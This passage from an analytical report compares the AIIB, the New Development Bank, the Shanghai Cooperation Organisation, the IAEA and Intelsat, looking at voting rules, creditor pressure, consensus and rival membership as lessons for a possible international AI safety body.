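Jin led the bank for its first decade and handed over to Zou Jiayi in January 2026. Both had represented China at the World Bank, but Zou has closer ties to the party, having held senior posts in its anti-corruption arm and its political advisory body. Development banks normally have a president from the sponsor's country. The Asian Development Bank, for example, has had only Japanese presidents.

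However, the AIIB's president has more power over loans than is usual. The directors delegated authority to him to approve some projects from 2019, and by the end of 2023 Jin had used it to approve 36 projects worth $4.8 billion, making up 14 percent of all approvals, according to AIIB's *CEIU Delegated Authority Report* (2024). The directors can choose to decide any project themselves, but they live abroad and must rely heavily on what management tells them. Pickard argued that a resident board would have noticed the problems he described. Canada's representative on the board had never been in contact with him and did not know about his complaints until he resigned.

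Outsiders have few ways to make up for this. The bank has a mechanism for complaints from people who believe that one of its projects has harmed them, but according to Zhu, it had registered none by March 2026. Yet some people are unhappy with the bank's projects. At the Canadian hearing, a member of parliament listed allegations of forced displacement at AIIB projects in India and Indonesia.

In 2024, an external reviewer recommended sweeping changes to the AIIB's accountability mechanism (Goyal 2024, *External Review Report Recommends Sweeping Changes to the AIIB's Independent Accountability Mechanism*). The board then told the unit that runs the mechanism to reach "consensus" with management on any changes, which gave management a say over an office that is supposed to check it. The draft that followed left out five of the reviewer's eight recommendations, according to Urgewald's *AIIB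 Misses Its Chance to Be Accountable to Local Communities*.

Campaigners have also asked for clearer rules on what the bank discloses, and the bank's internal review recommended telling the public more about how it makes decisions. Outsiders would therefore have difficulty finding out if Beijing were in charge, though none of this shows that it is.

Chinese leaders have blurred the line between the bank and Chinese policy. Premier Li Qiang told the bank's 2025 annual meeting that the bank should remain "truly international", and in the same speech called for more synergy with the Belt and Road. Jin had asked Pickard to distinguish the bank from the Belt and Road in public. In its early years the bank mattered little to the Belt and Road. Hameiri and Jones wrote for the Lowy Institute in 2018 that about a third of the AIIB's $3.5 billion in loans appeared to be related to it. By comparison,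 two Chinese state banks had reported $101.8 billion of Belt and Road lending in 2016 alone.

### Why has the bank mostly behaved well?

Western governments that joined the bank tend to credit their own presence for its independence. Kuhn told the committee that Canada had persuaded the bank to stop investing in coal, against what China might have wanted. It is unclear how much China minded, since Xi had promised in September 2021 that China would build no new coal power plants abroad, more than a year before the directors approved the bank's updated energy strategy by consensus in November 2022. The decision to move the meeting from Moscow is better evidence of Western influence, since Russia presumably wanted to keep it and China had no obvious reason to move it.

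Another explanation is that the bank needs to borrow cheaply from bond investors. This fits the Russian case well, because management was concerned about the bank's finances and a bank without Western members made a similar decision. It would also explain why the AIIB is much stronger in some areas than in others. Investors care about credit ratings, sanctions and whether borrowers repay, and the bank has been careful about all of these. Investors have less reason to care whether villagers can get a complaint registered. Western governments and campaigners do care about that, but they have achieved little on it in ten years.

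China may also want the bank to improve China's reputation. Kirk describes the bank as "designed to please" and therefore an effective instrument of Chinese soft power. This motive would explain the bank's loans to India and why it sends experienced staff to the World Bank's clients. China would also have lost little by leaving the AIIB alone, because Chinese state banks could finance whatever the AIIB would not.

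These motives are hard to separate because they support one another. Pickard said the bank displayed G7 countries as "trophy members" to attract Western capital and avoid hostile policies in Washington. If so, Western members helped the bank with investors even when they said nothing at board meetings, and China had a financial reason to keep them happy. Canada's absence since 2023 is a weak test of how much Western members matter, because Canada had only about 1 percent of the votes and Germany, Britain and Australia stayed.

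The evidence suggests that bond markets best explain why the AIIB put its activities in Russia on hold, and that reputation best explains where it lends. Western members probably influenced particular decisions. The AIIB has not yet faced the harder test of a dispute in which Beijing badly wants something that investors and Western members oppose, such as a dispute over Western sanctions on China itself.

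## What happened to the New Development Bank without Western members?

If Western members kept the AIIB respectable, a similar bank without them should have behaved worse. The New Development Bank (NDB) is a reasonable test. Like the AIIB, it lends for infrastructure and has its headquarters in China, and it opened at about the same time, but no Western country has joined it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the NDB's founders also chose very different voting rules.

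### The bargain of 2014

The BRICS governments first formally raised the idea of a joint bank at their 2012 summit in New Delhi. Hofman and Srinivas (2022), in *New Development Bank's Role in the International Financial Architecture*, trace the idea to political and economic dissatisfaction. The five governments signed the founding treaty, the *Agreement on the New Development Bank*, in Fortaleza, Brazil, in July 2014.

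Each founder subscribed $10 billion of capital but, as at the AIIB, had to pay in only a fifth of it. Votes are exactly proportional to shares, without the basic votes and founding member votes that the AIIB adds, so each founder started with 20 percent of the votes.

China gave up the most, since its economy was larger than those of the other four combined, but it got the headquarters, in Shanghai. South Africa got the first regional office. The president must come from one of the founders in rotation, and each of the others supplies at least one vice-president. The drawback of equal shares is that the founders can't keep them while raising more capital unless South Africa, by far the smallest economy among them, pays as much as China.

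Most decisions, including those on loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. Admitting or suspending a member, raising capital and removing the president need a *special majority*, which means four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes. The treaty also limits how far new members can dilute the founders:

- The founders together must keep at least 55 percent of the votes.
- No other member may hold more than 7 percent.
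- Members that do not borrow from the bank may together hold no more than 20 percent.

The table shows how the special majority works, first with the original five members and then with the founders at their 55 percent minimum, which is 11 percent each if they keep equal shares.

| Founders' combined votes | Who opposes the proposal | Founders in favour | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
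| 100% | One founder | 4 | 80% | Passes |
| 100% | Two founders | 3 | 60% | Fails |
| 55% | One founder | 4 | 89% | Passes |
| 55% | Two founders | 3 | 78% | Fails |
| 55% | All the other members | 5 | 55% | Fails |

Any two founders can block a decision, but one alone cannot, no matter how many countries join. China therefore needs a partner to stop a capital increase at the NDB, but it can stop one by itself at the AIIB.

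The same rules would have given Western governments little reason to join. They would presumably have joined as non-borrowing members, whose 20 percent of the votes is well short of the third needed to block a special majority. At the AIIB, by contrast, Western members can block a supermajority decision if they all vote together.

### Lending, ratings and members

The NDB is smaller than the AIIB and has a slightly lower credit rating, but it is a functioning bank. It reports that it had approved $42.9 billion for 140 projects by the end of March 2026.

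| | NDB | AIIB |
|---|---|---|
| Financing by March 2026 | $42.9 billion, 140 projects | About $70 billion, more than 300 projects |
| Credit rating | AA from Fitch, AA+ from S&P | AAA |
| Members | 10 | 111 approved |
| Who can block a capital increase | Any two founders | China alone |

The gap in lending mostly reflects the gap in capital. The NDB's founders subscribed about half as much as the AIIB's members have, so the NDB has approved roughly as much relative to its capital. However, its lending is not growing quickly. It approved $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Brasil 247's *BRICS Consolidates the NDB as the Global South's Bank* (2026), compared with an average of about $4 billion a year since it opened. At the 2025 annual meeting, the bank's president, Dilma Rousseff, reported that it had disbursed $22.4 billion of the $40 billion approved by then.

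Rousseff, a former president of Brazil, also gave figures for the bank's borrowing costs, which Molina reports in *New Development Bank consolidates strategic expansion and reinforces commitment to sustainable development*. The bank had sold dollar bonds at about 0.65 percentage points above the swap rate, a standard benchmark for interest rates. On a $1.25 billion bond, that margin costs about $8 million a year. Its renminbi bonds had cost as little as 0.24 points above their own benchmark. The two margins have different benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that investors consider the bank a fairly safe borrower. The AIIB's higher rating should let it borrow more cheaply.

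The bank's membership has grown slowly, and sources disagree about who belongs. It had ten members in August, after Uzbekistan joined on 5 June (Fernández, *Iran Says It Will Join the BRICS Bank*, 2026). The other newcomers are Bangladesh, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Algeria. Yet The Rio Times' *BRICS Expansion* (2026) counts Colombia as a member, and Zimbabwe's finance minister announced in July that the bank had admitted Zimbabwe (Xinhua, *Zimbabwe joins BRICS New Development Bank*, 2026). Iran's government said in September that the BRICS countries had agreed to let Iran in (Sputnik, *Iran Set to Join BRICS New Development Bank*, 2026).

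Much of the confusion probably comes from the gap between approval and membership. The governors had approved Uzbekistan by July 2025, almost a year before it joined. They had approved Uruguay by June 2022, but it is still not one of the ten members.

The absence of Western members can't explain all of this slowness. Two founders can block an applicant at the NDB, while the AIIB admits members by a simple majority. The NDB's founders also lose voting share whenever a country joins, and the bank describes its policy as "gradual, balanced" expansion. In September, BRICS leaders asked for quicker consideration of applications from BRICS countries, according to The Pioneer's *NDB crucial institution for promoting sustainable development* (2026).

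The bank has made more progress in lending in its members' own currencies, which protects borrowers from swings in the dollar. TV BRICS's *BRICS New Development Bank expands local currency lending and green finance* reports that Rousseff put the local-currency share of the loan portfolio at about 25 percent and expected 30 percent in 2026. The share was 46 percent for projects approved in 2025. Even if all new lending matched that, the portfolio would have to grow by nearly a third to reach 30 percent overall, leaving aside repayments. The 2026 target therefore looks ambitious for a bank that approves $3 billion or $4 billion a year.

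### The suspension of Russian business

The NDB has to borrow most of what it lends, largely by selling bonds. By mid-2025 it had disbursed more than twice the $10 billion that its founders were due to pay in. Its main prospectus for selling up to $50 billion of bonds internationally is dated 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. The bank was still updating that prospectus in June, according to its *Base Offering Memorandum Supplement* (2026).

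Six days later, the New Development Bank (2022) announced that it was suspending new business in Russia because of "unfolding uncertainties and restrictions". It cited "sound banking principles", which the treaty requires it to apply to all its operations. The statement did not condemn the war. Doing so would have been difficult because the treaty bars the bank from interfering in members' politics and allows only economic considerations in its decisions.

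Russia could not have blocked the hold with its own votes, because the directors decide on loans by simple majority and Russia had about a fifth of the votes. The hold covered only new business, and Russia remained a member, keeping its shares and its seat on the board.

Stopping new loans to Russia did not satisfy the credit rating agency Fitch, which cut the bank's rating from AA+ to AA in July 2022, with a negative outlook. Russia still owned almost 20 percent of the bank. Fitch's main concern was that worse access to the US capital market could damage the bank's business model, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Fitch downgrades Brics bank because of Russian links* (2022). The NDB relied on borrowing dollars long-term at low rates and passing those rates on to its own borrowers.

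The bank could still borrow in China. In May 2022 it sold a 7 billion yuan bond there, then worth just over $1 billion, according to Devex's *BRICS-led development bank takes credit ratings hit over Russia links*. It had not tried to sell a new dollar bond since the invasion. Rousseff later said that the bank had been unable to raise money in international markets for 15 months.

The bank returned to the dollar market in April 2023 with a $1.25 billion green bond, and had to pay investors a premium. Its chief financial officer, Leslie Maasdorp, said none of the money would be lent to Russia (Gold, 2023, *BRICS bank returns to global capital markets after Russian invasion*). A month later Fitch kept the bank's AA rating and raised its outlook to stable. The recovery was slow, however. Fitch (2024) noted that the green bond was still the bank's only long-term dollar bond since Russia invaded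 Ukraine. According to its president, Dilma Rousseff, the bank raised $16.1 billion in 2024.

New members were also supposed to help, by bringing in capital and making Russia's stake less prominent. But they can't make it much less prominent, because even if the founders' combined share fell to its 55 percent minimum, Russia would still have 11 percent of the votes, assuming the founders kept equal shares.

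### Will the bank lend to Russia again?

In May 2026, Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, who was then chairing the bank's board of governors, announced that the governors had found a way to resume financing in Russia. He said they would put it into effect under the bank's next strategy, which runs from 2027 to 2031. The bank held its annual meeting in Moscow that month, whereas the AIIB had moved its 2022 meeting away from the city.

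In September, Rousseff told Vladimir Putin that the bank had done Russia a "deep injustice" and now seemed to have found a way to correct it, according to RIA Novosti's *В НБР рассказали о решении несправедливости в отношении России* (2026). Putin has proposed a new investment platform based on the bank.

The sums expected so far are small. Russia's federal budget includes $84.4 million from the NDB, about 0.2% of the total the bank has approved, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *BRICS New Development Bank May Resume Lending to Russian Projects*, which summarises an October report in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. The money would go to infrastructure in small historic towns and to modernising the courts, and lending might resume in 2027. But Russia's finance ministry said any direct payments would depend on sanctions and on the bank's links to Western financial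 markets. Russia is also due to repay earlier loans between 2027 and 2029.

The founders may have bent another rule for similar reasons. Under the treaty, the presidency rotates and a president's five-year term is not renewable. Rousseff took over in 2023, partway through a term, and the governors unanimously gave her a new term lasting until July 2030. A change of president in 2025 could have put a Russian in charge, which would have made it harder for the bank to reassure bond investors.

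### Did creditors do the work of Western members?

The simplest explanation of the suspension is that the NDB needed dollars. It had no Western directors to argue for a halt, and the four founders other than Russia had no quarrel with Russia that would explain one. The AIIB, which had Western directors, took much the same step at the same time. The two banks had very different members, but both needed to borrow from international investors.

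China could be another explanation, since it was a founder of both banks and may have wanted to protect them. But it had only a fifth of the votes at the NDB and would have needed support from other members, which had their own reasons to agree. South Africa's government refused to condemn the invasion, but the country had received almost $3 billion in cheap loans from the bank. BusinessLIVE (2022) called the bank the only concrete benefit that South Africa got from BRICS. Even without a vote at the NDB, creditors can put pressure on voting members by making the bank's loans more expensive.

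These creditors were worried about Western sanctions on Russia, so much of their influence came from the governments that had imposed the sanctions, and they were not neutral judges of the bank's conduct. The United States could put pressure on the NDB without joining it because the NDB depended on the dollar. If the invasion had brought no sanctions, investors would probably have had much less to object to.

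Investors' influence was also narrow. They cared about the bank's access to money, and the bank stopped the business that threatened that access, but they had no comparable reason to care who chaired its meetings. The case therefore supports only the claim that outside creditors can discipline an institution with no Western members on matters that affect its ability to borrow. An AI safety body would probably not sell bonds, so this discipline would have to come from another source.

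### Does it matter that members resent it?

One objection is that the NDB complied only because it had no choice, so its compliance gives outsiders little reason to trust it. There is plenty of evidence of resentment. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow was unhappy with some of the bank's practices, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：金砖国家新开发银行的运作需要适应制裁* (2026). Rousseff's talk of "injustice" is more striking because it came from the head of the bank that made the decision, though she was speaking to Putin and had reason to be polite.

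Russia apparently still values its membership, even though the bank would not lend to it. Ryabkov called the bank important and valuable. In September, Putin said its financing was a good result, though far below what was needed, as Sputnik reported in *Putin Praises BRICS New Development Bank Funding 123 BRICS Projects* (2026).

The resentment matters little to an investor deciding whether to buy a bond. The bank kept its promise not to lend the money to Russia, and investors don't need it to agree with the sanctions. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because members who resent a constraint will look for ways to escape it. The obvious way for the NDB is to borrow and lend more in local currencies. The bank has good commercial reasons to do this, but it would also make a future threat to its dollar borrowing less serious.

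If the New Development Bank (NDB) came to borrow mainly in renminbi, it would still depend on creditors, but Chinese investors would matter more than Western ones. China could also block new renminbi bonds, because the treaty requires the NDB to get a member's approval before selling bonds in that member's territory or currency. This would give China a kind of influence that the founders' equal shares were meant to prevent.

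## What does the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation show about enlargement under consensus?

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) has grown from six members to ten, even though any member can block almost any decision by objecting. Two of the newcomers, India and Pakistan, fought each other in May 2025. Members hold no shares or weighted votes, and the SCO sells no bonds, so it has no creditors to satisfy.

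### From border talks to a charter

The SCO grew out of talks about the old Soviet border with China. In April 1996 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed on ways to build trust between their militaries along the border, and a year later they agreed to reduce their forces there. Uzbekistan joined the five in June 2001, when all six founded the SCO and signed a convention against terrorism, separatism and extremism. A year later they signed the SCO's Charter, which took effect in September 2003.

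The Charter (Shanghai Cooperation Organization, 2002) gave China few formal privileges. The secretariat is in Beijing, but its secretary-general serves a single three-year term, and the post rotates among members in the alphabetical order of their Russian names. Staff posts are also divided among members by quota. The AIIB, by contrast, has had only Chinese presidents.

SCO bodies decide by consensus under Article 16 of the Charter, and members can object only while the body is considering the decision. Two other clauses make this rule less rigid. A member can record its own opinion without blocking the decision, and members with no interest in a project can stay out while the others go ahead.

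The exception is suspending or expelling a member, which takes "consensus minus one", so the state concerned has no say. Any other member can still block the decision. India could hardly get Pakistan suspended over terrorism, for example, because China would probably object.

Every member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation must agree before it admits a state or amends its Charter, as with most of its other decisions. Each new member can therefore veto nearly any decision, including the admission of later applicants and any attempt to weaken the veto.

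If each member had a 5 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would pass about 74 percent of the time with six members (0.95^6) and about 60 percent of the time with ten (0.95^10). But real governments don't object at random, and it matters a lot who the new members are. Growing from six members to ten raised the number of pairs that might quarrel from 15 to 45, and one of the new pairs was India and Pakistan, who were already rivals.

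### Who joined, and why Russia wanted India

India and Pakistan joined the SCO together in 2017. Russia had supported India's membership for years, and the usual explanation is that it worried about China's growing economic weight in Central Asia. India was a large power with old ties to Moscow and a quarrel with Beijing, so it could help balance China from inside the organisation. China favoured Pakistan, and since either sponsor could have blocked the other's candidate, admitting both was the obvious deal.

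If this explanation is right, Russia may not have minded that enlargement would make decisions harder. China could not easily use the organisation to replace Russia in Central Asia if its members rarely agreed on anything ambitious.

Iran joined in 2023, and other members then had to take a position on its conflict with Israel and the United States. Belarus, a close ally of Russia, joined in 2024 and has caused no comparable public dispute. No full member has joined since, and The Express Tribune (2026) listed the same ten members in September.

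The SCO has found it easier to add states that have no veto. *Bishkek's real test* (Shantesh Kumar Singh, 2026) lists two observers and fourteen dialogue partners at the time of the SCO's 2026 summit in Bishkek. Leaders at that summit signed a Charter amendment that creates an "SCO Partner" category (BelTA, *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit*, 2026). States applying for full membership can also attend many meetings, but the SCO's admission rules exclude them from decisions.

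### How India disagrees

India has never endorsed the Belt and Road, mainly because part of it runs through territory that Pakistan controls and India claims. The SCO has still issued declarations that praise the programme. In Xinhua's text of the Bishkek Declaration, eight named members reaffirm their support for it. The only members not listed are China, which proposed the programme, and India. The Tianjin Declaration of 2025, which Friends of Socialist China's *Tianjin Declaration advances roadmap for Shanghai Cooperation Organisation* quotes at length, handled the disagreement in the same way.

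This is a neat solution because India can accept a document stating that eight other governments support something. But it limits what China gets. Xi still could not claim the SCO's endorsement of the Belt and Road, even though he told the Bishkek summit that China saw the organisation as a priority area for the initiative (Ma, Chu and Li, 2026, *Xi puts forward four-point proposal at SCO Bishkek Summit*).

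The same approach failed when defence ministers met in Qingdao on 26 June 2025. Two months earlier, gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly Indian tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and the two countries fought in May. The Pioneer's *Rajnath refuses to sign SCO document* (2025) reports that Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, refused to sign the joint communiqué because it did not address cross-border terrorism, and the meeting ended without one. By India's account, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Rajnath Skips SCO Note Over Terror Silence*, it rejected the text after its proposed wording on terrorism was "not acceptable to one particular country".

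India had taken a third approach earlier that month. On 14 June the SCO strongly condemned Israel's air strikes on Iran. India announced almost at once that it "did not participate in the discussions" on the statement (ThePrint, 2025). Shanthie D'Souza, a public policy researcher quoted in UMass Amherst's *Shanthie D'Souza quoted in Al Jazeera on India distancing itself*, explained that India has to maintain defence ties with Israel and economic ties with Iran.

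The Wire noted that the SCO's statement did not indicate that any member had dissociated itself. This seems to follow the letter of Article 16, since a state that stays out of a discussion does not object during it. But it hurts the SCO's credibility by making its statements harder to rely on. Anyone who read only this statement would have thought that India had condemned Israel.

India has more power to block decisions in the SCO than European governments have at the AIIB, where they need other members' help to block even a major decision. India has mostly used that power to decline to endorse documents, and only the Qingdao meeting ended without one.

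### Two summits

Leaders repaired the damage from Qingdao at their Tianjin summit on 31 August and 1 September 2025. Their declaration recognised victims on both sides by condemning the Pahalgam attack and attacks in the Pakistani province of Balochistan, including one on a train. AsiaNews (2025) called this a partial victory for Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, but the members did not endorse India's accusation against Pakistan.

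The Tianjin Declaration also condemned Israel and the United States by name for their strikes on Iran in June, and this time India joined in. Claus Soong, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, said in Asia News Network's *Xi, Putin and Modi huddle in Tianjin as China pitches SCO unity* that this could be a shift in India's position after the United States put 50 percent tariffs on it in August. Soong also thought the passage on Pahalgam gave India enough recognition "to feel respected". India may have accepted the passage on Iran in return for the one on Pahalgam, but nobody has published a record of the negotiations.

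A year later in Bishkek, the members used weaker language even though they had more to condemn. Strikes on Iran had killed many civilians and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. SCO leaders offered condolences and called the strikes a violation of the UN Charter, but The Wire (2026) pointed out that they did not say who had carried them out. India probably wanted the names removed. It may not have been the only one, since Central Asian governments are also building economic ties outside the SCO and had their own reasons not to offend Washington.

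India also got some things it wanted in Bishkek. The Charter amendment makes English an official language alongside Russian and Chinese, a change that IANS's *Several India-led and backed initiatives find place in Bishkek Declaration* (2026) lists among India's priorities. Members repeated their opposition to "double standards" on terrorism, a phrase that India and Pakistan can each read as a criticism of the other.

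### Security work and its critics

The SCO's main security body is the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure in Tashkent, which coordinates members' work against terrorism, separatism and extremism and organises joint exercises. In 2025 members agreed to create a larger centre based on it that would also cover information security and organised crime. In Bishkek they approved regulations for that centre and rules for the executive committee of an anti-drug centre in Dushanbe. The declaration calls for both centres to start real work as soon as possible, so neither seems to have done much yet.

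Outsiders can't easily judge the Tashkent body's results, because much of its work consists of governments passing information to one another. Shantesh Kumar Singh leaves open whether ten states with incompatible intelligence systems can share intelligence. India and Pakistan are an extreme case, because each accuses the other of supporting the terrorists they would be sharing information about.

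Human rights groups worry about the cases where members do cooperate. Groups including Human Rights in China and the International Federation for Human Rights have argued that governments use shared lists and quick extraditions against political opponents and asylum seekers, and return some of them to countries where they risk torture. They also say the SCO's definitions are too broad.

The definitions in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) counter-terrorism convention are broad. They cover acts meant to achieve "political, religious, ideological, or other ends" by influencing the authorities. An organisation counts as terrorist if someone plans an offence in its interests. Read literally, that could include an exile group with no part in the plan. This breadth does not prove that any particular extradition was abusive, but people on a list have little protection if one is. The UN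 eventually gave people on its al-Qaida list an independent ombudsperson. The SCO Charter has nothing similar and leaves disputes to consultation among the member governments.

The consensus rule does not help here either, because it protects member governments from one another but not a person whom all of them are willing to act against. Russia has no reason to object when China asks Kazakhstan to return a Uyghur activist. A Western member might have objected, but it probably would not have joined a body with these definitions.

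### The bank that has not opened

China first proposed an SCO development bank in 2010, and members agreed to it politically in Tianjin fifteen years later. The Bishkek summit then ended without a founding agreement, capital commitments or a launch date, according to *SCO Summit Delivers Institutional Reform but Leaves Development Bank Unsettled* (Bland, 2026). Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan have both offered to host the headquarters. Heads of government called for the bank again in October, when it was still under negotiation.

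The dispute is partly about votes. *SCO At 25* (Gurjit Singh, 2026) reports that China wants a bank like the AIIB, with capital weighted to favour its large economy, while Russia and India prefer a different design. The Times of Central Asia's *SCO Economic Ambitions Outpace Agreement* (2026) adds that members want different things from a bank. Iran, which is under sanctions, wants to trade in national currencies, whereas China and India do a lot of business with Western countries. Smaller members mostly want another lender. Tajikistan does 70 percent of its foreign trade with SCO countries but received only $350 million of direct investment from them in 2025.

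Enlargement does not explain the first seven years of delay after China proposed a bank, because the SCO still had only its six founding members then. Russia's reluctance to help China become Central Asia's main lender is a better explanation.

Consensus is not a complete explanation either. Article 16 lets interested members carry out a project without the rest, and the Bishkek Declaration refers only to progress among the members concerned, so China and the Central Asian states could probably have founded a bank without Russia or India. China took roughly that course with the AIIB, which opened a little over two years after Xi proposed it, because governments that disliked the plan could stay out but not stop it. Presumably China did not want to offend Russia over the SCO bank, or did not need the bank enough to try. China can fund its partners without a multilateral bank. At Tianjin it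 promised them $280 million in grants and $1.4 billion in loans, according to PISM's *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc* (2025).

Even existing arrangements have been slow to absorb new members. The SCO has a consortium through which national banks cooperate on financing, but three years after Iran joined the organisation, leaders in Bishkek were still calling for an Iranian bank to be let in.

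### Statements on AI

The leaders issued a separate declaration on AI in Tianjin, but Geopolitechs' translation does not list India among the nine states making it. Those states welcomed several initiatives from members, including a Chinese capacity-building programme and a Russian conference, which may be why India stayed out. The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025) reported that India accepted the passages on AI in the general Tianjin Declaration. In those passages, the member states assert every country's equal right to develop and use AI and promise to guard against its risks.

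The commitments are soft, and cooperation on AI applications and funding is voluntary. CADE's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high* describes the declaration as supporting a Central Asian AI centre in Dushanbe and an SCO mechanism for AI cooperation. In the translation, however, the members only "note" the first initiative and "take note" of the second, which in diplomatic language falls short of agreeing to carry them out.

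Members went a little further in Bishkek, where they signed a memorandum on AI and agreed on a concept for regional data and computing centres. Their declaration also opposes the deliberate use of AI to endanger people's lives or to harm a state's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity, but it doesn't specify who would check compliance. A government can sign such a statement without changing anything it does, which is probably why all ten members could agree on it.

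### Too divided to act, or built for contact?

Critics say the SCO is too divided to do much. Gurjit Singh says it reflects Eurasia's deep divisions and attributes the slow progress on the bank to internal differences. The leaders adopted 28 documents in Bishkek, but according to Bland these did not settle the bank's membership, governance, capital or location. The declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine, in which Russia, a founding member, is fighting.

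Defenders reply that this is the wrong test, because the SCO exists to keep rivals in contact. The Charter supports them, since the first goal it lists is strengthening trust and good relations between members. India's defence minister attended the Qingdao meeting a month after the fighting with Pakistan. That week, India's national security adviser also met China's foreign minister in Beijing (CFR, 2025). Modi's trip to Tianjin was his first to China in seven years, and a year later he was in the same room as Pakistan's prime minister in Bishkek. Salvemini goes further in *Two Symphonies, One World*, a newsletter arguing that WAICO follows the SCO's design, and credits the SCO with showing that an institution can be credible without the United States.

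The contact is real, but it is much harder to show that it changed anything. India and China had other reasons to improve relations in 2025, including American tariffs on both. Membership did not prevent the deadly clash on their border in 2020 or the fighting between India and Pakistan. The SCO probably makes it easier for leaders to meet, because attending a summit looks less like a concession than visiting a rival does. This benefit is useful but smaller than Salvemini claims. The best evidence that such talks can reduce danger is still the two border agreements of 1996 and 1997, which predate the organisation and had only five parties.

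Both readings can be right, since the features that make the SCO slow also make it safe to join. India would have been much less likely to join an organisation in which China, Russia and Pakistan could outvote it. After joining, India made common positions on terrorism and Iran harder to reach. Broad membership under consensus therefore somewhat reduces the organisation's ability to make decisions, and the members have limited this effect by letting states opt out.

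How well opting out works depends on the task. If India stays out of a railway or data centre project, the others can build it anyway. Opting out works less well for a common limit, such as one on troops near a border or on the training of AI systems, because the state that opts out may be the one whose behaviour worried the others.

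## What happened when the United States was the sponsor and its rivals had to decide?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union joined one of the main international bodies the United States proposed and refused to join another. It was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. In 1964 it turned down an invitation to Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, and it later founded a competitor. Moscow called Intelsat a tool of American business, much as Washington later warned that the AIIB would be a diplomatic tool of China, so this kind of suspicion isn't limited to institutions that China sponsors.

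### How the Soviet Union came to join the IAEA

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, mainly to reverse the nuclear arms race. As Fischer explains in *Looking back*, the agency was meant to reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, until neither country had enough for a surprise knockout attack. Later, it would also monitor a freeze on new production.

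The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the plan unless both sides promised not to use nuclear weapons. The United States started drafting the agency's founding treaty with a group of mostly Western countries instead, and by early 1956 the Soviet Union had joined the talks, probably because the agency was going ahead anyway. Seventy countries, including the Soviet Union, signed the treaty on 26 October 1956, according to Hansard (1957), the British parliamentary record.

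By then the plan asked much less of the superpowers. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations, 1957) lets each member decide how much nuclear material to make available, if any, and which information would be helpful to share. The agency's safeguards are the inspections and accounts that check whether anyone is diverting material to weapons. They covered only what the agency had supplied and whatever else governments asked it to check. The Soviet Union could therefore join without admitting any inspectors. This made joining easy, but it meant that the agency could do little about the arms race. Fischer writes that by 1957 there was no early prospect of the agency carrying out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had set for it.

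The Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. This prevented smaller states from launching an agency that the nuclear powers ignored. It also favoured the West, since three Western powers could meet this requirement without the Soviet Union, which needed at least two of them to meet it.

The Soviet Union ratified on 8 April 1957, before any other country on the list. Twenty states had ratified by 19 July, but the Statute was not yet in force because they included only one of the five, the Soviet Union. The United States, Britain, Canada and France completed their ratifications on 29 July, and the Statute took effect that day.

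### A guaranteed seat without a veto

The agency's Statute reserved board seats for the five members most advanced in nuclear technology. It didn't name them, but nobody could plausibly have left out the Soviet Union, which in 1954 became the first country to connect a nuclear reactor to a power grid. In any of eight world regions that had none of the five, the most advanced member also got a seat.

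| Seats on the original board | Number |
|---|---|
| Most advanced members in nuclear technology | 5 |
| Most advanced members in regions those five left out | 5 |
| Other producers of uranium and similar materials | 2 |
| A supplier of technical assistance | 1 |
| Members elected by the General Conference, where every state has one vote | 10 |
| Total | 23 |

The second row assumes that the leading five were the countries in the ratification clause. Two of the four countries eligible for the two producers' seats, Czechoslovakia and Poland, were Soviet allies.

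Each board member had one vote. Most decisions needed a simple majority, and the budget needed two-thirds. The Soviet Union had a permanent seat, but neither it nor the United States had a veto. The Soviet Union could accept losing votes because the board could not impose inspections on it, and any member that disliked an amendment to the Statute could leave. The agency was based in Vienna, the capital of a neutral country, although its first director general was an American congressman.

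### From resisting safeguards to supporting them

The Soviet bloc resisted safeguards in the IAEA's first years. Many developing countries distrusted them too, as did some West European governments that wanted to protect Euratom, their own nuclear organisation. According to the IAEA's account, Soviet policy changed in 1963, when Moscow decided to give safeguards the Eastern bloc's full support. The likely reasons it gives include two that are unrelated to how the board votes: the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which had become its harshest critic after receiving Soviet help with the bomb.

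Around the same time, the United States started handing the IAEA responsibility for safeguards on American nuclear exports to countries outside the European Economic Community. This gave the agency far more to inspect. Neither superpower could effectively pressure both blocs, but each could now expect the other to pressure its own allies and customers.

Rivals could agree more easily because most of the inspections took place in other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards but put no such duty on the five that had them. The Soviet Union opened some of its own civilian plants to inspectors only in the 1980s. The case is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to watch third parties, but much weaker evidence that they would let inspectors see their own most advanced work, which an AI safety body might need to examine.

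The government in Taipei signed the IAEA Statute for China in 1956. The People's Republic joined in 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test. As a nuclear power it had little to fear from inspections, and by then the agency was well established and both superpowers supported it.

### Intelsat and its American majority

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose a shared one because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to avoid a monopoly by the American telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served mainly rich countries. American officials negotiated with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Americans kept the talks out of the UN because they expected the Soviet Union to cause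 delays and developing countries to demand one vote each.

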